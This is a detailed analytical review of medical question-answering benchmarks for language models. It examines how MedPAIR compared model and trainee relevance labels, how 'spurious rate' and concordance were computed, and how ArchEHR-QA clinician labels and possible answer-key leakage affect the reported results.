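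In one example, Hong and colleagues added the sentence "The patient's aunt mentioned that her parrot has teardrop-shaped feathers" to a MedQA question. The correct answer was smudge cells, the burst white blood cells seen in a common type of leukaemia, and one of the wrong options was teardrop cells, a type of misshapen red blood cell. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that Meta released in 2024, answered correctly without the added sentence but chose teardrop cells with it. When the researchers had the model write out its reasoning, the text described the parrot as a red herring but then used it as a clue, and the model still chose teardrop cells. When they blocked the model's attention to the sentence, it chose smudge cells again.

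The model reported that the parrot was irrelevant, and the trainees would surely have agreed, but the sentence about the parrot influenced the model's behaviour more than any other. A study that compared only labels would have recorded a match between the model and the trainees on that sentence.

A model can correctly judge a sentence irrelevant and still be misled by it, because judging relevance and choosing an answer are different tasks. Judging whether a parrot matters to a diagnosis of leukaemia only takes general knowledge. The choice of answer depends on everything that makes one option more probable than another, which can include a word that appears in both the vignette and the option. A language model may not use the same information for both tasks. Hong and colleagues also examined the models' internal representations of the sentences. In 78% to 93% of the questions where a distractor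 had turned a right answer into a wrong one, the distractor was the sentence that fitted the rest of the case least well. The models therefore had information that could have identified the distractor, but the distractor still changed their answers.

A model can also cite a finding that made no difference to its answer. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), Afolabi and colleagues asked commercial models to explain their answers to 100 MedQA questions, then hid one step of the reasoning at a time and asked again. According to *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), only about 10% of the steps changed the answer when hidden, and hiding a step improved the answer about as often as it made it worse. In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026), Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi instead removed clinical concepts from the questions. Of the concepts that models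 had cited, 23.3% changed the answer when removed.

These figures probably make self-reports look worse than they are. Both studies removed one item at a time, so they have the same redundancy problem as the gout example. A good doctor with five reasons for a diagnosis would usually keep it after losing one, and that would not mean the reasons were made up.

### How much self-reports reveal

Another way to test self-reports is to ask whether they help someone predict what the model will do next. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) did this with 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3. Each model answered yes-or-no questions about short profiles and explained its answers. Some profiles described patients, and the model had to decide, for example, whether a patient had heart disease. A second model then tried to predict the first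 model's answer to a profile that differed in one or two details, once with the explanation and once without it.

The researchers measured the improvement as a share of the largest improvement possible:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictions were right 80% of the time without the explanation and 85% with it, the gain would be 0.05 / 0.20, or 25%. The actual gains ranged from 11% to 37%. Explanations written by other models that had given the same answer helped less, even when those models were stronger, which suggests that a model's explanation contains some information specific to that model. However, 5% to 15% of the explanations were so misleading that all five predicting models predicted the next answer incorrectly. The rate was about 15% for the smallest model and 6% to 9% for most of the larger ones.

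This evidence for self-reports is stronger than the removal studies' evidence against them, because it does not depend on a single detail being decisive. But it concerns written explanations of short profiles, which can describe how two findings work together. Labels for 21 separate sentences may be less informative, because they show only whether each sentence matters.

Self-reports also vary from one run to the next. Bolla and colleagues asked six models each question ten times and compared the key concepts they listed. They divided the number of concepts two lists shared by the number of distinct concepts across the two, so two lists of five with one concept in common would score 0.11. The models averaged between 0.03 and 0.14. Some of this variation may be only in wording, since a model can describe the same finding in several ways. MedPAIR's labels should be more stable, because GPT-4o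 had to sort a fixed set of sentences into three categories. But Hao and colleagues list inconsistent self-reports among their study's limitations, and three runs are few for measuring how much the labels vary.

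## How far the two sets of relevance labels agree

Of the four models in MedPAIR, Llama-70B agreed with the trainees most often and Qwen-72B least often. Hao and colleagues report the agreement as a percentage they call concordance. GPT-4o's figures come from its self-reported labels, and the other three models' come from ContextCite.

| Benchmark | Questions | Llama-70B | Qwen-14B | GPT-4o | Qwen-72B |
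|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU professional medicine | 193 | 70.7% | 56.9% | 50.5% | 26.9% |
| JAMA Clinical Challenge | 582 | 62.1% | 59.1% | 45.2% | 45.5% |
| Medbullets | 207 | 66.6% | 53.9% | 45.2% | 49.8% |
| MedXpertQA | 318 | 69.3% | 51.9% | 52.1% | 51.8% |
| All | 1,300 | 65.9% | 56.2% | 47.7% | 44.9% |

Concordance did not rise with accuracy in these results. GPT-4o answered 95.6% of the MMLU questions correctly but only 16.4% of those in MedXpertQA, and its concordance was close to 50% on both. Qwen-72B was the most accurate of the three open models on the MMLU questions, at 89.3%, but had by far the lowest concordance there. Choosing the right option and finding the right details may be largely separate skills, or concordance may be too rough a measure to detect a connection between them.

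### What the percentages count

Hao and colleagues do not fully define concordance. Their table's title, "Relevance Label Concordance", suggests that it is the share of all sentences to which the model and the trainees gave the same label. But they conclude from the results that the models missed more than 30% of the sentences the trainees had marked as highly relevant, which follows only if concordance is the share of those sentences that the model also marked as highly relevant.

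The two sets of labels can differ a lot, as they do in the case of the woman with low back pain. This is the only case where the paper prints the models' labels next to the trainees'.

| Sentence, in brief | Trainees | GPT-4o | Llama-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 29-year-old woman has had low back pain for five days | High | High | High |
| Her new job involves walking several miles a day | Low | Low | High |
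| The pain does not radiate, and she has had no injury | Low | High | High |
| Her only medication is oral contraceptives | Irrelevant | Irrelevant | Low |

Llama-70B's agreement with the trainees on these four sentences is anywhere from 25% to 100%, depending on the method of counting.

| What counts as agreement | GPT-4o | Llama-70B |
|---|---|---|
| The model marks the trainees' high-relevance sentence high | 100% | 100% |
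| The model gives the same one of the three labels | 75% | 25% |
| Both mark the sentence high, or neither does | 75% | 50% |
| Both mark the sentence irrelevant, or neither does | 100% | 75% |

The published figures probably come from the first method, since it fits the researchers' explanation. It would also help explain why concordance varied so much between questions, with standard deviations of 20 to 40 percentage points. When the trainees mark only one sentence high, this method can only give 0% or 100%.

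### The back pain case, sentence by sentence

Everyone marked the opening sentence high. It gives the patient's age and complaint, which a reader needs to make sense of the question.

Hao and colleagues suggest that Llama-70B may have put too much weight on the walking in the second sentence. The labels can't show whether it did, because the matching rule forced most of them. The trainees marked one sentence high, but Llama-70B has three high labels, so *k*, the number of high labels the rule gives a model, seems in this case to include the trainees' low-relevance sentences too. With three high labels among four sentences, Llama-70B's labels had to differ from the trainees' on at least two, whatever its scores were. The labels show only that Llama-70B scored the contraceptives lowest, and the trainees also considered them the least relevant detail.

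The trainees may have misjudged the relevance of the walking job. Sacral torsion is a diagnosis from osteopathic medicine, a branch of medicine that also trains its doctors in hands-on treatment of joints and muscles. Osteopathic schools commonly teach that the sacrum twists slightly to one side and then the other during normal walking, and that right-on-right and left-on-left torsions follow this movement. They associate the other two torsions more with bending and twisting. If the question's writer had this in mind, the walking job narrows ten options to two, and no other sentence helps nearly as much. The walking job should then be highly relevant by MedPAIR's definition.

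Most of the trainees had probably never learned this, since only three of the 34 students in the published table attended osteopathic schools. Hao and colleagues also treat the walking as a nonspecific background detail, although they accept that long walks with an uneven posture could contribute to the problem. GPT-4o rated the walking low as well, so some of the measured concordance may reflect a shared mistake.

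The trainees' low label for the third sentence is easier to defend. Pain that does not radiate suggests a joint or muscle problem more than a trapped nerve, but this does not help choose among the ten options, which are all mechanical problems of the sacrum. The absence of an injury could make some options less likely, since a fall can also disturb the joint, but MedPAIR's instructions place findings that rule out alternatives in the low category. GPT-4o's high label is therefore a real disagreement with the trainees, who were probably right.

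### Comparison with chance

Some of the agreement in MedPAIR would occur even if a model chose sentences at random. If the trainees mark 10 of 21 sentences as highly relevant and a model picks 10 at random, the average concordance is 10/21, or 47.6%. Qwen-72B's overall concordance of 44.9% would then be slightly worse than chance.

Hao and colleagues give neither a chance level nor a chance-corrected statistic. They also don't report what share of sentences the trainees marked high, so 10 of 21 is only an illustration. If the model and the trainees mark the same number of sentences high, Cohen's kappa for "high" against "not high" has a simple form:

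κ = (*c* − *h*) / (1 − *h*)

Here *c* is the share of the trainees' high-relevance sentences that the model also marked high, and *h* is the share of all sentences that the trainees marked high. The table applies this to the overall results of the three ContextCite models, assuming that *c* equals the published concordance and that *h* is the same for every vignette.

| Sentences the trainees marked high | Chance level | κ, Llama-70B | κ, Qwen-14B | κ, Qwen-72B |
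|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 21 | 23.8% | 0.55 | 0.43 | 0.28 |
| 10 of 21 | 47.6% | 0.35 | 0.16 | −0.05 |
| 14 of 21 | 66.7% | −0.02 | −0.31 | −0.65 |

The published figures could therefore mean that all three models agreed with the trainees to a fair degree, or that none did better than chance. The first two rows are both plausible, but the last is unlikely, because a model would score far below chance only if it consistently ranked sentences in the wrong order. Llama-70B's kappa would be 0.35 in the middle row, close to the 0.39 between the two Mayo Clinic specialists who marked laboratory results, although the tasks are very different.

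The chance level would be higher if *k* always included low-relevance sentences, as it seems to in the back pain case. With 10 high-relevance and 6 low-relevance sentences out of 21, a random choice of 16 would include 76% of the trainees' high-relevance sentences on average. All three models would then have done worse than guessing, which is hard to believe, so either the researchers handled the back pain case differently from the rest or concordance measures something else.

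Qwen-72B's 26.9% on the MMLU questions is oddly low. These vignettes average 16 sentences, so a random choice would do just as well if the trainees marked only four or five of them high, and better if they marked more. Random errors in the scores would pull the result towards the chance level, not below it, so the cause is probably systematic. If many sentences tie at a ContextCite score of zero, the software may list the later ones first and miss the opening sentences that the trainees rated highly. Hao and colleagues don't explain the result.

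### Why GPT-4o's figure is not comparable

GPT-4o's 47.7% and Llama-70B's 65.9% are not directly comparable, because GPT-4o could mark any number of sentences high. Suppose again that the trainees mark 10 sentences high. If GPT-4o marks only five, all of them among the trainees' 10, its concordance is 50%. A ContextCite model that has to choose 10 and gets four wrong scores 60%. GPT-4o could also score 100% by marking every sentence high.

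Chance concordance is also different for a model that labels freely, because it equals the share of all sentences that the model marks high. If GPT-4o marked 8 of 21 sentences high, chance concordance would be 38%, and 47.7% would be modestly better than chance. Publishing the number of sentences GPT-4o marked high, and the share of those that the trainees also marked high, would resolve most of this uncertainty.

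Even with identical numbers of high labels, the gap could come from the methods rather than the models, because Hao and colleagues did not run both methods on the same model.

### Where the labels differ

Hao and colleagues describe two kinds of disagreement. Models sometimes treat an extreme but irrelevant laboratory value as important, and they sometimes miss a subtle detail that the trainees considered crucial. In the swollen-knee case, a very low vitamin D level would be an example of the first kind, since it would not help a doctor choose between gout and pseudogout. It is unclear how common these disagreements are, because the researchers do not count them and the back pain case contains no laboratory values.

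Paying attention to an extreme value is also not always a fault. A dangerously high potassium level needs treatment even when the exam question is about something else. Marking it as relevant to that question is an error by MedPAIR's definition, but ignoring it would be a worse mistake for a doctor.

The trainees and the models agreed more closely on where the relevant sentences were. Sentences at the start of a vignette received the highest ratings in the trainees' labels, GPT-4o's labels and the ContextCite scores. GPT-4o differed from the trainees mainly in the middle, where it marked slightly fewer sentences as highly relevant and more as irrelevant. The opening usually gives the patient's age, sex and main complaint, so it matters for nearly every question. Agreement on the opening is therefore easy to reach, and a rule that always picks the first few sentences would match some of the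 trainees' labels without using any medical knowledge.

Sentence length could have a similar effect. The trainees' high-relevance sentences averaged 21.2 words, against 15.4 for the rest, and were longer on all four benchmarks. A rule that picks the longest sentences would probably beat random guessing. ContextCite may partly behave like such a rule, since removing a long sentence usually removes more information. A fair test of whether a model shares the trainees' medical judgement would compare it with simple rules based on position and length, which are harder to beat than chance. Hao and colleagues did not make this comparison, but anyone could calculate it from their released labels.

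### Clinicians' labels on real hospital notes

Clinicians have labelled sentences in a similar way outside exam questions. *A Dataset for Addressing Patient's Information Needs related to Clinical Course* (Soni and Demner-Fushman, 2026) describes ArchEHR-QA, a set of 134 cases from intensive care units and emergency departments. Each case combines a question from a public health forum with part of a real patient's discharge summary, the document that hospital staff write when a patient leaves. The question and the summary come from different people, so the researchers looked for summaries that could answer the question and lightly edited the question to fit.

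The researchers labelled each sentence of the notes as essential (the answer must use it), supplementary (it supports the answer but isn't necessary) or not relevant. Licensed clinicians from Centaur Labs, which also supplied MedPAIR's trainees, then reviewed the labels and wrote a short answer. The excerpts average 25.7 sentences, of which 25.7% are essential and 20.1% supplementary. The researchers had already cut paragraphs with no relevant sentences, so the remaining irrelevant sentences are probably harder to spot than those in a full hospital record.

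The clinicians kept 77.1% of the labels. Demner-Fushman, who is also a doctor, reviewed the labels after them and kept 84.7%. In the first review, 40% of the changes moved sentences from essential to supplementary, and 27% moved them from essential to not relevant. In the second, 56% of the changes moved sentences from essential to supplementary. Judging by the size of the final dataset, those changes affected between about a fifth and a third of all the sentences then marked essential. The reviewers therefore agreed much less on which sentences an answer needed than on the labels overall.

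Soni, Gayen and Demner-Fushman (2025), in *Overview of the ArchEHR-QA 2025 Shared Task on Grounded Question Answering*, give an example. A patient with sludge in the bile duct asks why doctors recommended ERCP, a procedure that reaches the duct with a flexible camera, when medication might have flushed the sludge out. The clinicians marked four sentences of the note as essential:

- Doctors placed a stent to drain a blockage caused by stones and sludge.
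- The patient came back for another procedure because liver tests were getting worse.
- The first stent had become blocked.
- Doctors removed the stent and several stones.

The clinicians marked one sentence as not relevant that reported pus draining from the duct and said the patient should stay on an intravenous antibiotic. Many doctors would disagree, because pus in a blocked bile duct is a standard reason to drain the duct instead of relying on medication. The clinicians may have left the sentence out because doctors only found the pus during the procedure. But doctors also found the blocked stent during a procedure, and the sentence reporting it is labeled essential. A model that cites the sentence about pus loses points for a choice a good clinician could defend.

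### Scores in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have used ArchEHR-QA for two public competitions, in which teams build systems that pick out the essential sentences. The main score, F1, combines precision, the share of a system's chosen sentences that are essential, with recall, the share of the essential sentences that it chose:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A sample answer to the ERCP question cites four sentences, including the one about pus. Two of the four are essential, and it omits two other essential sentences, so precision, recall and F1 are all 50%.

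Twenty-nine teams entered in 2025, and the best final F1 was 58.8%. The organisers first scored the entries against preliminary labels, then rescored them once the clinicians' labels were final. ArgHiTZ fell from first place to twelfth, and its F1 fell from 60.5% to 50.1%. Its choices had not changed, so the ten-point drop came entirely from changes in which sentences were labelled relevant.

The 2026 competition used 47 new cases and made choosing the sentences a separate task. Majeedi, Gajjala and colleagues came first with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 (*Neural at ArchEHR-QA 2026*). Arvan, Haeri and colleagues came third with the newer GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 (*UIC-AIHealth4All at ArchEHR-QA 2026*), and Hosen, Hussein and colleagues came seventh with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro (*HealthNLP_Retrievers at ArchEHR-QA 2026*).

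| System | Precision | Recall | F1 | Precision if supplementary sentences count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majeedi and colleagues, GPT-4.1 | 60.2% | 67.6% | 63.7% | 77.8% |
| Arvan and colleagues, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 | 59.3% | 67.0% | 62.9% | 74.3% |
| Hosen and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 58.4% | 62.1% | 60.2% | 75.7% |

The best system missed about a third of the essential sentences, and about 40% of the sentences it chose were not essential. But nearly half of those non-essential sentences were supplementary, so many of the errors involve the distinction between essential and supplementary, which the clinicians themselves did not draw consistently.

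These scores are clearly better than chance. If the new cases have the same share of essential sentences as the rest of the dataset, a system that chose every sentence would get an F1 of about 41%. On the same assumption, the winning system and the clinicians agreed on whether a sentence was essential about 80% of the time, with a kappa of about 0.50. Physicians who marked important terms in patients' records agreed with each other to a similar degree, with a kappa of 0.51. These scores are better evidence of agreement than MedPAIR provides, because the share of essential sentences is known and practising clinicians reviewed the labels.

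However, the teams' models had help that the models in MedPAIR did not. Majeedi and colleagues used software that tried many versions of the prompt and kept the ones that worked best on 20 labelled cases. They also ran the model five times on each new case and took a majority vote. Hosen and colleagues put labelled examples in their prompt. The labels from both systems could therefore reflect the reviewers' habits as well as what the models would have chosen unaided. Soni and Demner-Fushman tested three open models on the earlier cases without such examples, and the best, Meta's Llama 4, reached 51.8%.

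A model can also choose the right sentences but use them incorrectly. Llama 4 got its best citation score on a case about a woman who had been given antibiotics in hospital. It cited the right sentences and correctly answered that she had pneumonia, but it also wrote that a chest X-ray had shown low oxygen levels. An X-ray can't measure oxygen. According to the note, doctors ordered the X-ray because her oxygen was low. A comparison of relevance labels would miss this mistake, because the model and the clinicians agreed on which sentences mattered.

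### Newer models

It is unclear whether today's best models would agree with clinicians more. In the 2026 competition, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 did no better than the older GPT-4.1, but the teams used different prompts, and a gap of less than one point on 47 cases could easily be chance. The scores may also be close to the highest the labels allow, since no model can match every clinician if clinicians disagree about which sentences are essential. Nobody has measured what F1 a clinician would get by labelling the same notes independently.

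No one seems to have repeated MedPAIR's comparison using models from 2026 and published the results. Hao and colleagues have added a new analysis of accuracy on 933 of the questions to the project's website, but no new concordance figures. The published concordance figures describe models from 2024, and the models that have since surpassed them in accuracy could agree with the trainees' labels either more or less than those models did.

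## What happens when sentences labelled irrelevant are removed

A model can label sentences differently from the trainees and still not need the ones they would leave out. Deleting those sentences tests this more directly. In round 1, Hao and colleagues had each model answer the questions using full vignettes. In round 2, each model read only the sentences that the trainees had labelled highly relevant, without those of low relevance or the irrelevant ones.

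### Four outcomes and the spurious rate

Each question has four possible outcomes.

| Full vignette | High-relevance sentences only | Interpretation by Hao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | The model relies on the same information as a person |
| Right | Wrong | The model may have relied on information that people consider irrelevant |
| Wrong | Right | The deleted sentences had distracted the model |
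| Wrong | Wrong | The question is hard, or the model is weak |

The spurious rate measures how often deletion turns a right answer into a wrong one:

spurious rate = (questions right on the full vignette but wrong on the shortened one) / (questions right on the full vignette)

If a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly on the full vignettes, and 8 of those 80 answers become wrong when the sentences labelled irrelevant are removed, its spurious rate is 10%. Answers that change from wrong to right don't affect the rate.

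A right answer in both rounds is weaker evidence than the table suggests. The opening sentence of the swollen-knee case would remain after the deletion, and a model could still guess gout from it. A model could also have relied on the beer in round 1, then on the crystals in round 2 after the beer was removed. The spurious rate would not detect either behaviour.

### How many right answers turned wrong

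The published rates range from 1.6% to 18.5%.

| Benchmark | Questions | Llama-70B | Qwen-72B | GPT-4o | Qwen-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU professional medicine | 193 | 1.6% | 2.6% | 2.1% | 9.8% |
| JAMA Clinical Challenge | 582 | 8.9% | 8.6% | 6.5% | 13.9% |
| Medbullets | 207 | 7.7% | 5.8% | 4.8% | 18.5% |
| MedXpertQA | 318 | 6.0% | 4.1% | 4.1% | 8.8% |

Qwen-14B, the smallest model, had the highest spurious rate on every benchmark. Concordance did not predict these rates. Llama-70B had much higher concordance than Qwen-72B, but also a higher spurious rate on three of the four benchmarks.

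These percentages appear to be shares of all questions, although the formula requires shares of the questions the model first got right. The four MMLU rates exactly match 3, 5, 4 and 19 questions out of 193. Only about a fifth of possible percentages would match a whole number of questions in this way, but 15 of the 16 rates in the table match a whole number out of their benchmark's total.

The choice of denominator matters most on hard questions. If GPT-4o first answered 16.4% of the 318 MedXpertQA questions correctly, it got 52 right. Losing 13 of those would give a spurious rate of 25% under the formula, compared with the published 4.1%.

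It also changes the count for GPT-4o on the JAMA questions, where its published accuracy rose from 68.5% to 78.7%.

| GPT-4o on 582 JAMA questions | If 6.5% is a share of right answers | If 6.5% is a share of all questions |
|---|---|---|
| Right on the full vignette | 399 | 399 |
| Turned from right to wrong | 26 | 38 |
| Turned from wrong to right | 85 | 97 |
| Right on the shortened vignette | 458 | 458 |

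Either way, the net gain is 59 questions, or about 10 percentage points, but some answers went from wrong to right and others from right to wrong. In the right-hand column, which is probably the correct one, deleting the sentences changed whether GPT-4o was right on 135 questions, nearly a quarter of the total.

Both columns assume that the 68.5% refers to the same 582 questions as the 78.7%. It probably doesn't.

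### Accuracy before and after

The table shows the published accuracy in round 1 and round 2, in percent.

| | MMLU | JAMA | Medbullets | MedXpertQA | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6 → 96.4 | 68.5 → 78.7 | 74.5 → 84.1 | 16.4 → 41.2 | 39.3 → 73.0 |
| Qwen-72B | 89.3 → 92.2 | 57.9 → 67.9 | 62.4 → 67.6 | 16.2 → 27.0 | 35.1 → 61.5 |
| Llama-70B | 77.9 → 92.2 | 48.1 → 66.8 | 48.7 → 69.6 | 14.9 → 21.4 | 30.0 → 62.2 |
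| Qwen-14B | 69.8 → 66.3 | 51.4 → 52.8 | 40.9 → 44.2 | 18.9 → 21.1 | 45.0 → 45.7 |
| Trainees | 84.2 → 89.3 | 55.2 → 64.5 | 65.8 → 76.4 | 23.5 → 59.5 | 48.3 → 67.2 |

The pooled figures in the last column aren't a valid comparison. GPT-4o gained between 0.8 and 24.8 points on the separate benchmarks, so it can't have gained 33.7 points on the same questions combined. Weighting each benchmark by its number of questions in MedPAIR also gives a different baseline.

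| Model | Round 1, as published | Round 1, weighted by MedPAIR's 1,300 questions | Round 1, weighted by the full benchmarks | Round 2, weighted by MedPAIR's 1,300 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 39.3% | 60.7% | 39.3% | 73.0% |
| Qwen-72B | 35.1% | 53.1% | 35.1% | 61.5% |
| Llama-70B | 30.0% | 44.5% | 30.1% | 59.9% |
| Qwen-14B | 45.0% | 44.5% | 32.2% | 45.7% |

With consistent weights, GPT-4o's pooled gain is about 12 points instead of 34, and Qwen-72B's is about 8 instead of 26.

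For the three larger models, the published round 1 figures match an average over the full benchmarks, which have about 4,050 questions, 2,450 of them from MedXpertQA. This could be a weighting mistake, but judging by the figures for each benchmark, the models also seem to have answered different sets of questions in the two rounds. GPT-4o's 95.6% on MMLU can't come from one run on MedPAIR's 193 MMLU questions, because 184 right answers would be 95.3% and 185 would be 95.9%. It matches 260 right answers on the 272 questions in the full benchmark. GPT-4o's round 1 figures for JAMA and Medbullets don't fit MedPAIR's smaller sets either, but all four of its round 2 figures do.

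If round 1 covered the full benchmarks, even the 12-point gain is unreliable, because round 2 covered only questions that at least one trainee had answered correctly, and these were probably easier for the models too. If GPT-4o had answered 437 of MedPAIR's 582 JAMA questions (75%) correctly on the full vignettes, then with 458 right after the deletions and 38 answers changed from right to wrong, 59 would have changed from wrong to right. That is a net gain of 21 questions, or 3.6 points. If it had started with 458 right, the net change would have been zero.

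The easier questions may not explain much of the change for every model. The trainees' filter removed the largest share of questions from MedXpertQA, yet Llama-70B's accuracy there rose by only 6.5 points. Easier questions can't have added more than that unless deleting sentences lowered accuracy.

The trainees' improvement from 48.3% to 67.2% has the same problem. The first figure covers all 2,000 original questions, while the second covers only 248 of the questions that passed the filter. All 2,918 correct responses in round 1 came from 1,404 questions. At an average of 3.1 responses per question, those questions received about 4,370 responses, so the trainees had already answered them correctly about 67% of the time with the full text. Luck inflates that 67%, because a question stayed in the set only if somebody got it right. Round 2 also had a larger share of the difficult MedXpertQA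 questions. The shorter text may therefore have helped the trainees somewhat, but probably by much less than 19 points.

Hao and colleagues also describe some of these results incorrectly. They write that Llama-70B's accuracy fell slightly on the MMLU questions, but their table shows that it rose from 77.9% to 92.2%. They give Qwen-72B's pooled accuracy after deletion as 62.2%, which is Llama-70B's figure.

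### The later analysis of 933 questions

Hao and colleagues have since published charts of a new analysis on the project's website. The analysis pools 933 questions, uses the same total for every condition and counts unanswered questions as wrong, which should avoid the mismatch between the two rounds. They don't explain in the accompanying text why the number of questions fell from 1,300.

The new analysis uses McNemar's test, which compares two sets of answers to the same questions. It ignores questions where the result stayed the same and checks whether the gains and losses differ by more than chance would explain:

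χ² = (gained − lost)² / (gained + lost)

For GPT-4o on the JAMA questions, 97 gains and 38 losses would give a test statistic of 59² / 135 = 25.8, which is very unlikely to arise by chance. With 59 gains and 38 losses, the statistic would be 4.5, which has a probability of about 3% if deletion had no effect. That would not pass the researchers' strictest tests, which divide a 1% threshold by 7 or 28. This division, called a Bonferroni correction, accounts for the fact that some results will look significant by luck when many comparisons are made.

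The charts put stars only on statistically significant improvements, so the stars don't show whether any of the declines were significant. The charts also highlight the best result among several ways of choosing sentences. The best of several noisy results tends to look better than it is, although the correction makes a false positive less likely.

There does not seem to be a revised paper. Hao and colleagues presented the work at a workshop at the NeurIPS machine learning conference on 30 November 2025. The conference abstract describes 1,300 questions. The website still refers readers to the original 2025 paper.

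### Deleting sentences by other labels

Hao and colleagues also removed from the vignettes the sentences that the models had labelled irrelevant, then had GPT-4o answer each version. The table shows GPT-4o's accuracy after deletion, calculated from the published gains.

| Who or what chose the sentences | MMLU | JAMA | Medbullets | MedXpertQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trainees | 96.4% | 78.7% | 84.1% | 41.2% |
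| GPT-4o, self-reported labels | 97.4% | 78.9% | 83.1% | 25.2% |
| Qwen-72B, ContextCite | 93.8% | 72.5% | 76.8% | 41.0% |
| Llama-70B, ContextCite | 93.2% | 69.2% | 74.6% | 38.8% |

These figures are more useful than the before-and-after comparison, because all the shortened versions probably come from the same 1,300 questions. In Hao and colleagues' results, GPT-4o's labels did about as well as the trainees' on MMLU, JAMA and Medbullets, with differences of only one or two questions on each. This conflicts with their statement that GPT-4o's labels were the least reliable and occasionally made performance worse. Accuracy fell below the published starting figure only with the ContextCite selections on MMLU.

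GPT-4o's labels matched the trainees' only about half the time, yet both selections led to nearly the same accuracy on these three benchmarks. Many vignettes probably contain more evidence than a reader needs, so two different selections can both be enough to answer the question. Some of the disagreement may therefore not affect accuracy. Another possible explanation is that GPT-4o kept more sentences than the trainees did.

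The ContextCite selections had to contain as many sentences as the trainees' selections. This only partly controls for the length of the text, because the trainees' high-relevance sentences were longer than average. GPT-4o scored 6 to 10 points higher on JAMA and Medbullets with the trainees' selections, whereas it should have done equally well with all the selections if shorter text alone helped. However, ContextCite's selections may have been unusually poor, because it can give low scores to important findings when several of them support the same answer.

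### How labels can leak the answer

The trainees' sentences may have worked well partly because the researchers used the answer key to filter the labels. Suppose some patients with a hot knee drink beer, which suggests gout, and also have an infected cut on the leg, which suggests a joint infection. If half of them have gout and the other half have a joint infection, a reader who sees both details can only guess the diagnosis.

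Suppose the trainees are also guessing. Those who choose gout label the beer highly relevant and the cut low, and those who choose infection do the reverse. The researchers then keep only the labels from trainees whose answer matches the key. As a result, the shortened text mentions only the beer in every gout case and only the cut in every infection case. A model that follows the remaining clue will be right every time, even though none of the trainees knew the answer.

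*Don't be fooled* (Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath, 2023) proves that when the selection of details depends on the correct answer, the selected details can predict that answer better than the full text does. It also proves that, for an ideal predictor, details selected without access to the correct answer can't on average predict it better than the full text. A language model is not an ideal predictor, so removing distracting text could still help it.

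In one of their examples, a hospital note reads "pt denies chest pain" ("pt" means patient). Based on the full note, the patient might have a 55% chance of returning to hospital, but hiding the word "denies" could make that chance appear to be 80%. MedPAIR deleted whole sentences, so it would not have produced this error, but deleting a sentence that points to another diagnosis can have a similar effect.

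*Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage* (2024) gives a formal test for this kind of leak. If *y* is the answer and *x*ₛ is the selected text, there is no leak when

P(*y* | *x*ₛ, the selector chose *s*) = P(*y* | *x*ₛ)

Knowing how someone chose the sentences should not change the probability of the answer. In the example, the mention of beer alone leaves the chance of gout at 50%, because the reader doesn't know what role the mention of the cut played in the choice. Once the reader knows that the filter kept the beer and removed the cut, the chance is 100%.

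In a similar comparison using hospital data, *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks* (Zhu, Li and Mao, 2026) tested four language models on several descriptions of the same 1,053 emergency patients. The models chose the correct diagnosis group out of 50 for 25.4% of patients when they read a reconstruction of what the hospital knew on arrival. Accuracy was 39.7% with summaries based on notes that doctors had written after making the diagnosis, and 45.3% with the history from the discharge notes. Deleting the names of diagnoses from all the texts did not narrow the gap.

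The most informative words included ordinary descriptions of symptoms, such as "melena", the black stool that can result from bleeding in the gut. Such a detail may be accurate and still reveal the answer if a doctor included it because of the eventual diagnosis. However, Zhu and colleagues note that the reconstruction lacked the history a doctor would have taken at the bedside, so some of the gap comes from useful information rather than hindsight. The effect in MedPAIR could be smaller, because the trainees could only select from the existing text.

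GPT-4o's own labels were not filtered using the answer key. Their good results on three benchmarks suggest that a shortened vignette can reach the same accuracy without information leaking from the key. On MedXpertQA, GPT-4o usually chose the wrong answer, so its labels may often have favoured sentences that supported a wrong option. This would help explain why its accuracy on that benchmark was only 25.2% with its own selection, compared with 41.2% with the trainees'.

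But a leak can't easily explain the results for Qwen-72B and Llama-70B. They also got most MedXpertQA questions wrong, and their ContextCite selections led to almost the same accuracy as the trainees' selections. GPT-4o may have labelled too few MedXpertQA sentences as highly relevant, so the sentences that were kept didn't contain enough information.

Researchers could test directly whether the relevance labels leak the labeller's answer by using labels from the 3,306 wrong responses that Hao and colleagues discarded to shorten the vignettes. If models then move towards the wrong option that the trainee chose, the selection of sentences carries information about the trainee's answer. If they still move towards the correct option, the improvement more likely comes from removing clutter.

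### When the answer should change

Deleting a sentence that rules out another diagnosis can justifiably change the answer. Suppose the man had a history of gout and his cultures were sterile, but nobody had examined his knee fluid for crystals. Gout would be a reasonable answer. Round 2 would omit the cultures, because they have low relevance under MedPAIR's instructions. A reader would then see a hot knee and a fever in a man with previous gout, with nothing to rule out an infection.

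A model that switched to septic arthritis would be responding sensibly to the missing test result, but the switch would still count towards the spurious rate as a sign that the model had relied on irrelevant information. This probably matters most for diagnosis questions with several plausible options. It also matters when the trainees missed an important clue, as they may have with the walking job in the back pain case.

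Deleting only the irrelevant sentences and keeping those of low relevance would help distinguish between these possibilities. If few right answers turned wrong, most of the published spurious rate would come from deleting minor clues and findings that rule out alternatives. If the rate stayed about the same, the models would probably depend on details such as the school bus, or their answers would be changing by chance.

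### Repeated runs and random deletion

Language models can give different answers to the same question. A setting called temperature controls how randomly they choose each word. In *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025) asked models general-knowledge questions ten times each and called a model consistent on a question if it gave the same answer at least nine times. Depending on the temperature, Qwen2.5-72B, the larger Qwen model in MedPAIR, was consistent on 87% to 96% of questions, and Llama-3.3-70B, a slightly newer version of MedPAIR's Llama model, on 94% to 98%.

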